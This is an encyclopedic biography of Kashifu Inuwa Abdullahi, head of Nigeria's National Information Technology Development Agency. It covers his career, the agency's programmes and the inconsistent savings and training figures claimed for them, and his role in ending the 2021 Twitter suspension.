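# Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, Director-General of Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency

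## Education, engineering career and appointment to NITDA

Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi (born 21 February 1980) is a Nigerian network engineer and the Director-General of the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the federal agency that carries out Nigeria's information technology policy and regulates the field. Before joining the agency, he built networks for the federal government and then worked on the Central Bank of Nigeria's computer systems. President Muhammadu Buhari appointed him Director-General in August 2019. He still held the post in November 2026, when allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) carried his remarks to a technology event in Kano.

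### The agency and its head

NITDA's purpose is "to plan, develop and promote the use of Information technology in Nigeria", according to an explanatory note in the agency's own copy of its founding law, *National Information Technology Development Agency Act 2007* (2007). The body of the law, printed in full in Laws of Nigeria's *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007), gives the agency fourteen functions. These include creating a framework for planning, standardising and regulating information technology, writing guidelines for electronic government, advising public bodies and private firms, proposing legislation, and supervising the organisation that manages Nigeria's .ng internet domain.

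Much of that is advice and encouragement, but NITDA's guidelines and standards are binding, and failing to comply with them is an offence. For a first offence, a court may impose a fine of ₦200,000, a year in prison or both. For later offences, it may impose a fine of ₦500,000, three years in prison or both.

In July 2026, NITDA began transferring responsibility for Nigeria's public key infrastructure to the National Identity Management Commission under a new identity law (Ojuokaiye, *NITDA Hands Over Public Key Infrastructure To NIMC Under New Identity Law*, 2026). This infrastructure is the system of digital certificates that computers use to check whom they are dealing with.

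A governing board has overall control of the agency, and the Director-General, who is also the board's secretary, runs it day to day. Both must follow general policy directives from a minister, whom the 2007 Act defines as the minister for science and technology. In practice, that role has moved to a different minister. Omoniyi, in *Tinubu reappoints NITDA Director and new special adviser on technology*, lists NITDA under the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy.

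The federal budget and a dedicated National Information Technology Development Fund finance NITDA. For most of Abdullahi's tenure, the fund's money came from a levy of 1% of profit before tax on companies with a turnover of at least ₦100 million in telecommunications, internet services, pensions, banking and insurance.

Since 1 January 2026, Section 59 of the *Nigeria Tax Act, 2025* has imposed a single development levy of 4% on the assessable profits of all companies except small and non-resident ones, with 8% of the proceeds going to the fund. The law firm Templars confirmed in *Understanding the New Nigerian Tax Regime* (2025) that this levy replaces the 1% charge, along with separate levies for education, engineering infrastructure and the police.

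NITDA now receives a much smaller share of company profits, but from many more companies. A bank with ₦1 billion in profit used to owe the fund ₦10 million. Under the new rule it owes a levy of ₦40 million, of which ₦3.2 million goes to the fund (assuming the two legal measures of profit are equal, though they differ slightly). Manufacturers and retailers, which used to pay the fund nothing, now contribute too. The agency must also submit its income and expenditure to the National Assembly for appropriation.

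Under the 2007 Act, the President appoints the Director-General, and the Act sets no professional qualification for the post. The term is four years, after which the President may reappoint the Director-General for another four years "and no more". The President may also remove a Director-General on the minister's recommendation.

### Degree, Cisco qualification and short courses

Abdullahi comes from Hadejia in Jigawa State, in north-west Nigeria. *From Jigawa to Abuja*, in The Guardian (Nigeria), is the fullest account of his youth. According to the article, he finished secondary school at Kafin Hausa in 1997 and studied computer science at Abubakar Tafawa Balewa University (ATBU) in Bauchi from 1998 to 2003. The degree is among the firmest facts in his biography, because *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi*, on ATBU's alumni site, lists him as a graduate and the published biographies agree on the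 subject and university.

Accounts of his character as a student are less well supported than his degree. The Guardian's article relies on two former teachers and a classmate, Abubakar Habib, who remembers him as the best student in mathematics and physics. A second account of his university years, in the newspaper BusinessDay, relies on one person, Abdulsalam Ya'u Gital, now dean of the university's Faculty of Computing, who introduces himself as a classmate and "longtime friend". BusinessDay labelled the piece partner content, a term newspapers use for material an outside party has paid for or supplied.

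Computers were scarce in Nigerian universities at the time, and Gital recalls that students mostly had to arrange their own access to them. The course focused on algorithms, programming, systems architecture and the principles of networks. Gital says Abdullahi already thought in terms of "systems, infrastructure, and scale". A friend could be expected to say this of a man who went on to run a national agency, but it may still be true.

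According to CIO Africa's *Kashifu Abdullahi Beats Nigeria's eGov Drum*, someone who had noticed his work offered him ₦1.5 million to develop a website, and that job led him into network engineering. The official biographies omit this job and begin his career with his first salaried post.

His main professional credential is the Cisco Certified Internetwork Expert (CCIE), an advanced qualification for network engineers from the equipment maker Cisco, and he uses the letters after his name. Three sources call him the first person in Nigeria's public sector to hold it: NITDA's official profile, *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, CCIE*; ICEGOV's *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi*, a biography for a conference on electronic government; and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Mr. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, CCIE*, a speaker's note from 2020. Elsewhere he is described as "one of the first".

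The biographies that call him the first are not independent of one another, so their number does not settle the question. The NITDA and ICEGOV texts share whole sentences, including the description of him as a "thoroughbred" professional, and the Chamber of Commerce note closely matches a newspaper profile. None of them gives the year in which he qualified or cites Cisco for the ranking. Two plainer sources do not call him the first. They are United Nations University's *Know the Expert "Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi"*, which introduces an interview of April 2025, and JICA's *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, CCIE*, his own 2025 curriculum vitae, published by the Japanese aid agency. It seems safe to say that he holds the CCIE, but he and his agency have claimed that he was the first, and nobody has documented it.

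Abdullahi's only degree is his bachelor's from Bauchi. He also holds certificates from executive programmes, which are short courses for working managers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harvard, Cambridge, Oxford, the Swiss business school IMD and London Business School.

Of his certificates, only those from MIT are named in the record. Techpoint Africa's *What we know about Kashifu Abdullahi, the new NITDA DG* (2019) lists two from the university's Sloan School of Management, one in Strategy and Innovation and one in Management and Leadership, both earned by August 2019. MIT's *Adewale Obadare*, the school's page on another Nigerian executive who holds certificates with the same titles, lists three-day courses that run five hours a day and cost $5,300 each. Participants earn a certificate by completing courses like these.

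The Chamber of Commerce note describes his studies at Harvard, Cambridge and IMD only as "Leadership and Management courses", without titles or years. His Oxford and London Business School courses can be dated roughly by when they first appear in his biographies. The 2019 and 2020 biographies mention neither. The ICEGOV text, which describes him as barely two years into his tenure, includes Oxford, and the NITDA profile, written about three years into his tenure, includes both. He may therefore have taken both courses while running the agency, though their late appearance in his biographies is weak evidence of this.

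One newspaper called Abdullahi "Harvard-trained", which refers to a short course. Senior officials in many countries take such courses.

### Galaxy Backbone and the central bank

Abdullahi's first long job was at Galaxy Backbone, the state-owned company that runs shared networks and computing services for Nigeria's federal government. According to NiRA, the association that manages the .ng domain, the government wanted the company to give all ministries a common platform because each was buying its own technology, the purchases did not fit together, and the state was spending a great deal of money for poor value.

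He began there as a network engineer, working on the cables, routers and settings that carry data between government offices, both in the field and on the team that kept the network running. His last role there was senior solution architect, a job that involves designing a combination of equipment, software and connections that meets a client's needs and works with what the client already owns.

Sources disagree on when he joined Galaxy Backbone. Technext's *Meet Kashifu Abdullahi, NITDA's Newly Appointed Director General* and the Chamber of Commerce note both date his time there from 2004 to 2013, while other accounts have him starting in 2005, 2006 or 2007. The 2004 and 2005 dates conflict with the company's own statement, reported by Odoh in *Galaxy Backbone Celebrates 20 Years Of Powering Digital Evolution*, that it began in 2006.

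The dates may have an innocent explanation. Yusuf Kazaure, quoted by NiRA, says the company began by taking over and merging existing government infrastructure. An engineer who had worked on one of those older networks since 2004 might well count the whole period as service with Galaxy Backbone. No source confirms this, and JICA's version of Abdullahi's CV gives no dates for the company. Its "20 years of experience" as of 2025 would put the start of his career at about 2005. It is safest to say that he started at Galaxy Backbone or a forerunner between 2004 and 2007 and left in 2013 or early 2014.

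In 2014 he moved to the Central Bank of Nigeria as a technology architect. The biographies credit him with contributing to three projects there, all related to running the bank's computer systems.

The first was a technology architecture repository, a central, structured record of an organisation's applications, databases, servers and networks, what each is for, and which depend on which. Without one, a department that wants a new system may not know that another department already owns a suitable one, and nobody can say with confidence what will break when an old server is switched off. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, the repository gave a "360 view" of the bank's infrastructure and made decisions about new investment easier.

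He was also on a team that rationalised the bank's software licences. Large organisations often buy software subscriptions department by department, and over time they accumulate unused licences and overlapping products. Rationalising means comparing the software an organisation pays for with what its staff use, then cancelling the surplus and merging contracts. The biographies report savings on annual subscriptions but give no amount.

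The Chamber of Commerce note calls him a "key resource" in developing technology standards for the bank, and states that these standards cut the average time to deploy or integrate a new system by over 20%. A reduction is plausible, because engineers can reuse earlier work if every new system must use the same few databases, operating systems and methods of exchanging data.

But the figure has no starting value, dates or source at the bank, and it relates to a set of standards that he and several others contributed to. It is best treated as unverified, like a claim in a CV. So is the claim that he produced seven designs for projects that "helped in achieving cashless society in Nigeria", since none of the seven is named.

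Shared networks, an inventory of systems and the removal of duplicate licences all help stop public bodies from paying twice for the same thing. At NITDA, he would ask the whole federal government to avoid such duplication.

### From technical assistant to Director-General

He joined NITDA in 2017 as technical assistant to Isa Pantami, its Director-General since 2016. Techpoint Africa reports that he came on secondment, so he remained an employee of the central bank while working at the agency. This fits with Technext's description of him as a principal officer of the bank until his appointment in 2019.

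The achievements credited to Abdullahi in these two years are large for an assistant. Technext reports that he overhauled IT project clearance (NITDA's review of technology projects before federal bodies spend money on them) and pressed agencies to share services, which together helped the government save over ₦16 billion. It also credits him with cutting costs by over 5% on major projects whose procurement he managed. According to the Chamber of Commerce note, he also coordinated initiatives that raised local production of information technology by over 200% in 2017, the year he arrived.

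According to both texts, he managed a strategy that increased the sector's contribution to Nigeria's gross domestic product by 13% or more in the second quarter of 2018. The increase cannot have been 13 percentage points. Buhari later put the sector's entire share of GDP at 18.44% for the same quarter of 2022, so a 13-point rise in 2018 would mean that most of the industry had appeared within a few months. The figure is more likely to have been the sector's share or its growth rate. Either way, it reflects the business of telephone and internet companies far more than the work of one NITDA official.

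When Abdullahi was appointed, Technext credited him with guiding over 300 infrastructure projects that were already complete. A year later he told Olaode, who profiled him for the newspaper ThisDay in August 2020, that NITDA had implemented over 300 "in the last one year". There may have been two sets of 300, but it seems more likely that the same figure was used for both periods. Olaode's article is openly admiring (it proposes Abdullahi as a future president, an ambition he disclaims) and repeats the career claims in nearly the words of the Chamber of Commerce note, so it does not independently support them.

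It is better evidence of how he saw his relationship with Pantami because he describes it himself. He calls Pantami his "boss and mentor" and says he played a "crucial role" in drawing up the plan Pantami had set for the agency. The plan's seven parts were regulation, training, digital government services, local content, digital inclusion, job creation and cybersecurity. He told Olaode that Pantami had started the project and that he was privileged to continue it.

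Buhari chose Pantami as a minister in the summer of 2019, which left NITDA without a head. On 20 August the President's spokesman, Garba Shehu, announced that Abdullahi, then 39, would take over immediately. Pantami became minister of communications, with NITDA under his ministry, so Abdullahi continued to report to the man he had been assisting. Abdullahi told Olaode that people were asking who he was.

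His first term was due to end in August 2023. In early February 2023, at the launch of two digital policies in the presidential villa, Buhari disclosed that he had already approved a second term "from 2023 to 2027". PRNigeria's *Why I Re-Appointed Kashifu Inuwa as NITDA Director General* (2023) reports that he based the decision on an evaluation of agencies under the communications ministry. The evaluation had begun in October 2022, and the report he received showed "outstanding performance" by NITDA. *President Buhari Renews Appointment Of NITDA Boss*, from the state broadcaster Voice of Nigeria, gives the same explanation and says the renewal was for four years.

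It is hard to judge how reliable the evaluation was. Neither report names the evaluators or gives any measure on which NITDA did well, and the agencies under review belonged to Pantami's ministry. Buhari was also speaking at a celebratory event, where he announced that the arrival of the satellite service Starlink had given Nigeria 100% broadband penetration, a figure that counts people who could buy a connection as if they had one. The speech does establish that there was a formal review and that Buhari gave it as his reason for the reappointment.

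In October 2023 President Bola Tinubu, who had succeeded Buhari in May, renewed Abdullahi's appointment, Omoniyi reported. Tinubu's spokesman, Ajuri Ngelale, issued a list of heads for the bodies under the communications ministry. The head of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission also kept his post, while the telecommunications regulator, the state satellite company and the postal service got new chiefs.

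Omoniyi does not say why Abdullahi was approved when Buhari had already granted him a second term, or how long the new appointment would last. The approval was most likely political routine. Buhari had promised a term that would begin only after he left office, and his successor went through the ministry's agencies one by one, deciding whom to keep. If so, the renewal confirmed Abdullahi's existing second term and could hardly have done more, since the Act permits only one reappointment.

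The double approval leaves a small doubt about when he must leave office. The eight years the Act allows end in August 2027 if counted from his first appointment. Tinubu's appointments took effect immediately, and four years from that date would end in October 2027.

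## Digital economy programmes and the results claimed for them

### The roadmaps

In 2020, Abdullahi explained to Olaode several of the seven priorities he had taken over from Pantami. He said regulation would make competition fairer and remove obstacles to business, and digital government services would let citizens contribute to government as well as use its services. He defined local content as technology made to suit Nigerian needs, and digital inclusion as the infrastructure people need to reach online services.

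NITDA turned similar aims into a plan with deadlines, the Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan for 2021 to 2024. *What to expect from Nigeria's IT roadmap*, a briefing by the consultancy Africa Practice, explains that the agency wrote the plan, that Pantami unveiled it as minister in April 2021, and that his ministry used it to carry out its wider digital economy policy. *All You Need To Know About NITDA's Strategic Roadmap And Action Plan* (Imah, 2021) lists the plan's seven pillars: developmental regulation, digital literacy and skills, digital transformation, innovation and entrepreneurship, cybersecurity, emerging technologies, and indigenous content.

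By late 2023, NITDA had met 64% of the plan's targets, according to *Kashifu Inuwa*, an opinion piece in The Guardian Nigeria. Its author, Labaran Saleh, an "IT enthusiast" from Kano, praises Abdullahi throughout and does not say who measured the 64% or which targets remained. In March 2023 another admirer, Hassan, had written in *Boosting the Nation's Digital Economy* that the roadmap contained 64 strategic initiatives. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, but somebody may well have turned the count of initiatives into a percentage.

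Abdullahi presented the second version, for 2024 to 2027, at a technology summit in Lagos in March 2024. Nairametrics (2024) reported that it has eight pillars, the first of which includes a target of 70% digital literacy by 2027. He released it as a draft for comment, according to Digital Times Nigeria.

### IT project clearance

The largest sums credited to Abdullahi come from IT project clearance, a review he inherited. Ibeh reported that the guidance NITDA promoted in 2025 upgraded guidelines from 2018, and Olorunfemi describes Pantami presenting clearance guidelines while head of the agency. Under Abdullahi, NITDA has tried to make more federal bodies comply. In March 2022, it won cabinet approval for measures to enforce clearance, according to The Fact.

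Abdullahi signed the current rules, NITDA's *Guidelines for Clearance of Information Technology Projects by Federal Public Institutions*, in April 2026. They apply to every organisation that the federal government established or owns, but projects below ₦10 million need no clearance.

A ministry that wants a ₦500 million records system, for example, first hires a firm licensed by NITDA to assess whether the project is justified and secure, will work with other government systems, and gives preference to Nigerian products. The ministry then submits the proposal through an online portal, and NITDA has ten working days to evaluate it. Its reviewers consider whether the project fits the ministry's mandate, whether it duplicates another one, and whether anyone in Nigeria can maintain the system after the sale. If they ask for more information and the ministry does not supply it within three to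 five working days, NITDA may reject the project.

Because this project costs at least ₦100 million, a licensed firm must also check the work until it is finished, at the project's expense. For projects between ₦10 million and ₦100 million, NITDA checks the work with the institution concerned. The company building a system may not check its own work. Abdullahi also plans to require that different organisations design, build and check each project, according to Nnamani (2026), in *NITDA clears 1,056 IT projects worth N3.84trn in three years*.

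The guidelines give no method for calculating savings and do not list price among the things NITDA must review. However, Riliwan (2026) reports in *Nigeria saves ₦319bn as NITDA Screens $1.5tn tech projects* that the agency examines costs and removes inflated budgets.

One method is to subtract the value of the projects NITDA clears from the value of those it receives. Abdullahi said in August 2026 that 326 federal bodies had submitted 1,092 projects worth over ₦4.24 trillion in the three years to July, and that NITDA had cleared 1,056 of them, worth ₦3.84 trillion. The difference is about ₦400 billion.

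Only part of that is likely to be a real saving. If NITDA stops a ministry from buying a ₦10 billion system that another ministry already has, the government may save most of the ₦10 billion, but it may save nothing if the ministry fixes its proposal and gets it cleared a year later. A price cut is also worth less than it seems if the ministry inflated its request because it expected one.

Abdullahi and his supporters have published several totals for the programme. In 2022, he gave one in dollars to ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure computer systems. The highest total appears in *How NITDA Saved FG N319bn though IT Project Clearance* (Ohwovoriole, 2026).

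| Date | Source | Saving claimed | Period or number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ISACA interview | Over $80 million | Since 2019 |
| March 2023 | Hassan | ₦306 billion | 823 projects |
| Late 2023 | The Guardian Nigeria | Over ₦311 billion | 988 projects in four years |
| 2025 | JICA copy of his CV | Over ₦312 billion | Not given |
| April 2026 | Ohwovoriole | Over ₦319 billion | 2025 alone |

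At the official exchange rate in 2022, $80 million was worth roughly ₦34 billion. In another account, the saving is over ₦45 billion, from 575 projects worth ₦1.4 trillion. The claimed total grew about ninefold between the 2022 interview and March 2023. A few very large projects or a new way of counting could explain the increase, but neither appears in these accounts.

After March 2023 the total rose only slightly, from ₦306 billion to ₦311 billion, ₦312 billion and then ₦319 billion, which looks like a running total for the whole programme. Yet Abdullahi said in April 2026 that NITDA had saved the ₦319 billion in 2025 alone. That would put the programme's total above ₦630 billion, so it seems more likely that he described the running total as one year's saving.

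But if ₦319 billion were a running total, clearance would have saved only about ₦8 billion since late 2023, even though in that time NITDA cleared hundreds of billions of naira less than federal bodies had asked for. The agency cannot have used the simple subtraction throughout.

None of these accounts cites an audit. The Auditor-General's office helped issue the 2026 guidelines, but that does not mean it has checked the savings. NITDA has also claimed a saving of ₦3 billion on a single project, but IT Pulse pointed out that the agency named neither the project nor the contractor. Clearance probably saves money, because ministries have to explain their purchases to someone who can refuse them, but the published figures are too inconsistent to show how much.

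Abdullahi has also been imprecise about the value of the projects. *326 MDAs Spend N3.8trn On Tech Since June 2023* (Aro-Lambo, 2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that 326 federal bodies had spent over ₦3.8 trillion on technology since June 2023. That is almost exactly the value of the projects NITDA had cleared, but clearance only gives a body permission to go ahead, and it may not have spent anything yet. *FG invests N4.5trn in IT in three years* (Nnamani, 2026) reports that on the same day he told American business representatives that the government had invested over ₦4.5 trillion in nearly the same period. This is more than the total value of the projects federal bodies had submitted for clearance.

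### Digital literacy and technical training

NITDA runs Digital Literacy for All, which it launched in 2024. The programme aims to make 70% of Nigerians digitally literate by 2027 and 95% by 2030, and began with a pilot that trained 152,790 people in 12 states, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *NITDA unveils digital literacy initiative, targets 95% coverage by 2030*. A NITDA workshop report (2025) gives the 2027 goal as 30 million people in the informal sector, 15 million in education and 5 million workers.

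Fifty million people is less than a quarter of Nigeria's population, so training that many would raise digital literacy to 70% only if nearly half of Nigerians were already digitally literate.

To reach market traders and villagers, NITDA works with the National Youth Service Corps, which places graduates in a year of national service. The agency says this part of the programme has had more than 20,000 trainers and 803,000 trainees. It is also working with the education ministry to put digital skills into the curriculum from kindergarten to university.

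Abdullahi unveiled a national dashboard for digital literacy in October 2026. It showed about 2.76 million "training achievements" (Nnamani, *Nigeria records 2.7m digital literacy beneficiaries*, 2026), under 6% of the 50 million target with little more than a year left. Much of this training is not NITDA's own work. EconoTimes' *Nigeria Records 2.76 Million Digital Training Achievements as Tracker Debuts* (2026) reports that the dashboard combines reports from public agencies, companies and charities going back to January 2022, two years before the programme existed. A version from a few days earlier listed 1,277,029 people as "verified digitally literate", according to the same article.

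The total had been about 707,000 at the start of 2026. Lailah Sanusi, a researcher at the firm Digitalcore who spoke at the unveiling, asked whether the total had grown because organisations were training more people or because they were reporting more. She said only 44 of the 244 organisations approved to use the dashboard had submitted data. Abdullahi warned that a count of people trained is not "the ultimate measure of national digital literacy" and that NITDA needed to find out whether those people could use what they had learned.

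This claim was more careful than those his supporters had made for him. In March 2023, Hassan put the number of Nigerians trained in digital literacy at 823,814, and Saleh put it at three million before the end of that year. Saleh's figure is hard to reconcile with a dashboard that showed 2.76 million three years later. He may have confused the number of people already trained with the target of a different programme, Three Million Technical Talent (3MTT).

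3MTT is a communications ministry programme that teaches technical skills for employment, such as programming. In his 2025 CV, Abdullahi says he "led" it. He has probably contributed, since NITDA's second roadmap includes developing technical talent, but the minister, Bosun Tijani, is in charge of the programme.

In November 2026 the ministry announced that 1.8 million people had registered since 2023 and that 179,000 had been trained, according to YNaija's *Federal Ministry Opens 3MTT Delivery Network, with N4 Billion in Partner Funding* (2026). The number trained is about 6% of the three million. For the next group of trainees, the ministry will tie its funding of training organisations to verified results, and it wants employers to say, before training begins, which jobs they need to fill. The announcement did not include how many of the 179,000 had found work.

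Abdullahi sometimes gives a single figure for both programmes. In August 2025 he said they had trained over 350,000 people in northern Nigeria since 2023 (Aimuengheuwa, 2025, *NITDA DG Says Nigeria's Digital Economy Must Empower, Unite and Transform*). The combined figure does not show how many people took a basic course and how many learned a trade.

### The Startup Act and data protection

Buhari signed the Nigeria Startup Act in October 2022. A technology company less than ten years old can apply for a "startup label", which makes it eligible for tax relief and other support. The Act also created a seed fund, managed by Nigeria's sovereign investment authority, and a council, chaired by the President, that sets policy. NITDA is the council's secretariat, so it handles the label and much of the daily work.

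Technology founders and officials in the presidency together drafted the bill that became the Act, and the National Assembly passed it. Abdullahi's agency took part and is now responsible for implementing the law.

His CV makes the stronger claim that the Act has boosted the technology industry and attracted more investment. The investment figures his supporters cite cannot show this, because nearly all of the money arrived before the Act could have had any effect. Saleh's total of over $4 billion covers 2019 to 2022, and Hassan's $3.8 billion covers 2019 to early 2023. In November 2026, four years after the signing, Abdullahi said NITDA was still working with JICA and the investment authority to set up six funds for startups, allAfrica reported.

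NITDA has given startups some direct help. Saleh credits it with arranging $373,000 and ₦382 million in seed funding, and Hassan counts 143 startups that received grants, training or sponsored trips to trade fairs. The funding is small compared with the billions that private investors supplied, but a first grant can matter a great deal to a company with no other backers.

Abdullahi also inherited the data protection rules. NITDA issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation in January 2019, seven months before he became Director-General, and Pantami presented it along with the clearance guidelines and other documents. Abdullahi was Pantami's assistant at the time and may have worked on the regulation.

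Abdullahi led NITDA when it put the regulation into practice. The agency licensed private firms to help organisations comply and audit them, which created a new line of business. He told ISACA in 2022 that NITDA had licensed 103 of these firms and that the regulation had created 7,680 jobs and ₦4 billion in revenue. Hassan gives the same number of jobs but values the market at ₦1.2 billion.

According to the CV, this work "led to the establishment" of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, and ICEGOV credits his "market-creating instruments" with establishing it. The CV's version is partly true, because the commission took over a system that NITDA had built and run. But Buhari set up the commission's forerunner, a data protection bureau, in 2022, and the commission itself was created by a data protection act that the National Assembly passed and Tinubu signed in June 2023.

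### Computer centres and the share of GDP

In 2020 Abdullahi told Olaode that "over 940" digital centres, technology hubs, innovation parks and community training centres had been built across Nigeria. His 2025 CV credits him with "over 648 IT centres". The first figure could include everything NITDA had built since its foundation and the second only centres from his own time in office, but neither source explains what it counts.

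Other figures suggest that some of the 648 "centres" in the CV may be deliveries of equipment. Hassan wrote in March 2023 that NITDA had deployed "601 digital infrastructure", a category in which he included desktop computers, laptops and iPads as well as buildings. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, credits the 2021 to 2024 roadmap with "over 683 digital infrastructure". The CV's figure lies between these two. In 2022 Abdullahi claimed only 160 digital economy centres in two years.

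In his 2025 speech, he said that NITDA had set up 101 e-learning centres, 13 community centres and one cybersecurity research centre in northern Nigeria over the previous two years. Someone could check these numbers by visiting the sites, but could not check a total that mixes buildings and laptops that way.

His supporters also credit NITDA with raising the technology sector's share of the economy. Saleh calls the agency "crucial" to an increase from 18.44% of GDP in the second quarter of 2022 to 19.54% a year later. Nigeria's statistics bureau calls this sector information and communication. It includes telephone and internet companies, broadcasting, publishing, film and music. Telecommunications makes up most of the sector, and a different agency, the Nigerian Communications Commission, regulates the telephone companies.

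A sector's share of GDP also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. Information and communication grew by 8.6% over that year and its share rose from 18.44% to 19.54%, which implies that the economy as a whole grew by only about 2.5%. If the whole economy had also grown by 8.6%, the share would have stayed at 18.44%, regardless of NITDA's performance.

In 2025 the statistics bureau moved the base year of its GDP series from 2010 to 2019 and changed the weight of each industry, so the older percentages cannot be compared with those published since.

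### Honours

Abdullahi's best-documented honour is ISACA's 2022 Inspirational Leadership Award. The association gave it to him for helping to bridge the digital divide by supplying computers and other equipment to rural areas and schools, and for providing virtual libraries. He had been an ISACA member since 2014. In the interview that marked the award, he said that under his leadership NITDA had sponsored events held by ISACA's Abuja chapter, paid for people to attend them, and hired ISACA professionals to train NITDA staff. These ties do not mean the award was undeserved.

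Hassan lists several more awards from before March 2023. The trustees of the African Achievers Award, in London, gave Abdullahi their prize, and Buhari gave him the National Productivity Order of Merit, a state honour. The Abuja Enterprise Agency, a public body that supports small businesses, gave him a special award in 2020 for "Driving ICT Development in Nigeria". Hassan gives no year or reason for the London prize or the state honour.

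The 2025 CV also lists the Nigeria Excellence Award in Public Service, in the digital innovation category, without a date or further explanation. According to Olaode, Abdullahi is a member of the Nigeria Computer Society and the British Computer Society.

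## The end of the Twitter suspension and the rules for online platforms

Abdullahi led the negotiations that ended Nigeria's seven-month suspension of Twitter (now X). He announced the settlement in January 2022. Later that year NITDA issued a Code of Practice for online platforms with users in Nigeria.

### The suspension of June 2021

On 1 June 2021, President Buhari posted a message on Twitter about separatists in south-eastern Nigeria. The region had tried to secede as Biafra in 1967, and the war that followed killed at least half a million civilians. Buhari wrote that those who had fought in the war would treat "those misbehaving today" in "the language they understand", according to Global Voices' *Access denied* (2021). Some readers took this as a threat of genocide, according to EFF's *Nigerian Twitter Ban Declared Unlawful* (2022). Twitter deleted the post as abusive and suspended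 the President's account for 12 hours.

Two days after the deletion, the information minister, Lai Mohammed, suspended Twitter indefinitely. He said people persistently used it for activities "capable of undermining Nigeria's corporate existence" (DW's *Nigeria suspends Twitter in the country indefinitely*, 2021). He also accused the company of double standards for ignoring violent messages from a separatist leader (ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria takes on Twitter as war-talk gets Buhari suspended*). Network operators began blocking the service on 5 June.

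Critics called the ban retaliation for the deleted post. The timing supports them, as does Mohammed's complaint about double standards, which probably referred to Twitter's treatment of the President. The government may also have resented Twitter because protesters against police brutality had used it to organise in 2020 under the hashtag #EndSARS. Obia (2025), in *Digital policy and Nigeria's Platform Code of Practice*, places both the ban and the later Code in the aftermath of that movement.

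The attorney general, Abubakar Malami, threatened to prosecute people who kept using Twitter. Later in June, the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ordered Nigeria not to punish anyone for using it while the court considered a challenge to the ban, according to CPJ's *West Africa court orders Nigeria to refrain from sanctioning media* (2021). Mohammed, meanwhile, had said that social media companies would have to register as Nigerian companies and obtain a licence from the broadcasting commission to operate in the country (DW's *Nigeria's Twitter ban exposes rift* (2021)).

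### The committees and the settlement

Buhari set up a seven-member committee under Mohammed to deal with Twitter. That committee created a 20-member technical committee from government agencies, chaired by Abdullahi, which negotiated directly with the company. Abdullahi did not have the power to lift the suspension himself. His committee recommended lifting it, Pantami put the recommendation to Buhari in a memo, and Buhari approved it.

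His statement of 12 January 2022, which PRNigeria's *President Buhari Lifts Suspension of Twitter Operation in Nigeria* (2022) printed in full, attributes five commitments to Twitter:

- It would establish a legal entity in Nigeria in the first quarter of 2022 and register it with the Corporate Affairs Commission, the national company registry.
- It would appoint a country representative to deal with the authorities.
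- It would comply with its tax obligations under Nigerian law.
- It would give Nigeria access to two reporting portals.
- It would respect Nigerian laws, culture and history, and work with the government and the industry on a code of conduct.

The two portals are for reporting violations of different rules. Officials can use the Partner Support Portal to report posts that break Twitter's own rules. An official might report an account impersonating a minister, and Twitter's staff would decide whether its impersonation policy applied.

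The Law Enforcement Portal is for reporting posts that may break Nigerian law, even if Twitter's rules allow them. The police or another law enforcement agency must include a legal justification with each report. Abdullahi called the two portals together "a comprehensive compliance apparatus", but Twitter, not the officials using them, decides whether to delete a post.

Twitter had these channels before its agreement with Nigeria. It had more than 80 partners in the European Union on the first portal by July 2019, and published guidelines for law enforcement requests, according to Global Voices' *Twitter's deal with Nigerian government sacrifices digital rights*.

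Twitter neither confirmed nor denied the terms, saying only that it was "deeply committed to Nigeria". Global Voices cites two other news organisations that support much of Abdullahi's account. The BBC understood that the company had largely agreed to the government's demands, and Rest of World reported that it had agreed to all of them in November 2021 but that bureaucracy had delayed the announcement.

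Peoples Gazette's *Buhari regime backs down on Twitter ban after 222 days* (2022) presents the outcome as a government retreat. The evidence partly supports this. The government restored the service in exchange for a promise to register, and the investigative newsroom ICIR searched the company registry that week and did not find Twitter. The broadcasting licence that Mohammed had demanded in June is not among the five commitments. But Twitter had rejected the demand to register and open an office, so it also made a concession if it accepted a local entity.

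Pending court cases may have added some pressure. Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group, had a case against the ban scheduled for 17 January, and the ECOWAS Court was due to give its judgment on 20 January (Media Rights Agenda's *Federal Government Announces Lifting of Ban on Twitter Operations in Nigeria*). Abdullahi did not mention either case in his statement.

### Which commitments Twitter kept

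Twitter probably kept the first commitment, at least for a time. Later in 2022 it told the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline carried, that it had established a legal entity in Nigeria and was complying with its tax obligations, but it did not say when it had done the former. By then its board had accepted a takeover offer from Elon Musk, who completed the purchase that October and later renamed the company X.

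The record of X's compliance after the sale is contradictory. NITDA stated in its report on 2023 that all the major platforms had registered with the Corporate Affairs Commission but that X had not filed its taxes (The Eagle Online, *NITDA flags X, TikTok for tax non-compliance in Nigeria*). In its report on 2024, the agency described a "complete lack of compliance" by X, saying the company had not incorporated in Nigeria and had no physical address or local compliance officer (Akintaro, 2025, *Meta, X flout Nigeria's Internet Code, risk NITDA sanctions*). Obia writes that X never kept the promise to set up a legal entity.

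X may have let its registration lapse, or NITDA may have accepted the company's word for the first report and checked the registry for the second. Either way, according to the agency, X had no local company or officer by the end of 2024, so it was not meeting the first two commitments.

The company also seems to have broken its tax promise after the sale, since NITDA reported no filing for 2023 and Akintaro reports that X met none of the requirements in 2024. Global Voices reports that Twitter gave the government access to both portals, but it is unclear whether the government kept that access after the change of owner. The promised code of conduct became the Code of Practice, though X stopped filing the reports that the code requires.

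### The cost of the ban and the case for the deal

NetBlocks, which monitors internet disruptions, estimated that the suspension cost Nigeria over $250,000 an hour. At that rate, the 222-day ban (5,328 hours) cost about $1.3 billion.

That figure roughly estimates the economic activity the ban could have disrupted. It does not measure what businesses lost, because NetBlocks uses national economic statistics rather than company accounts. It also applies one hourly rate to all 222 days, which assumes that a shop losing customers in June had found no other way to reach them by December.

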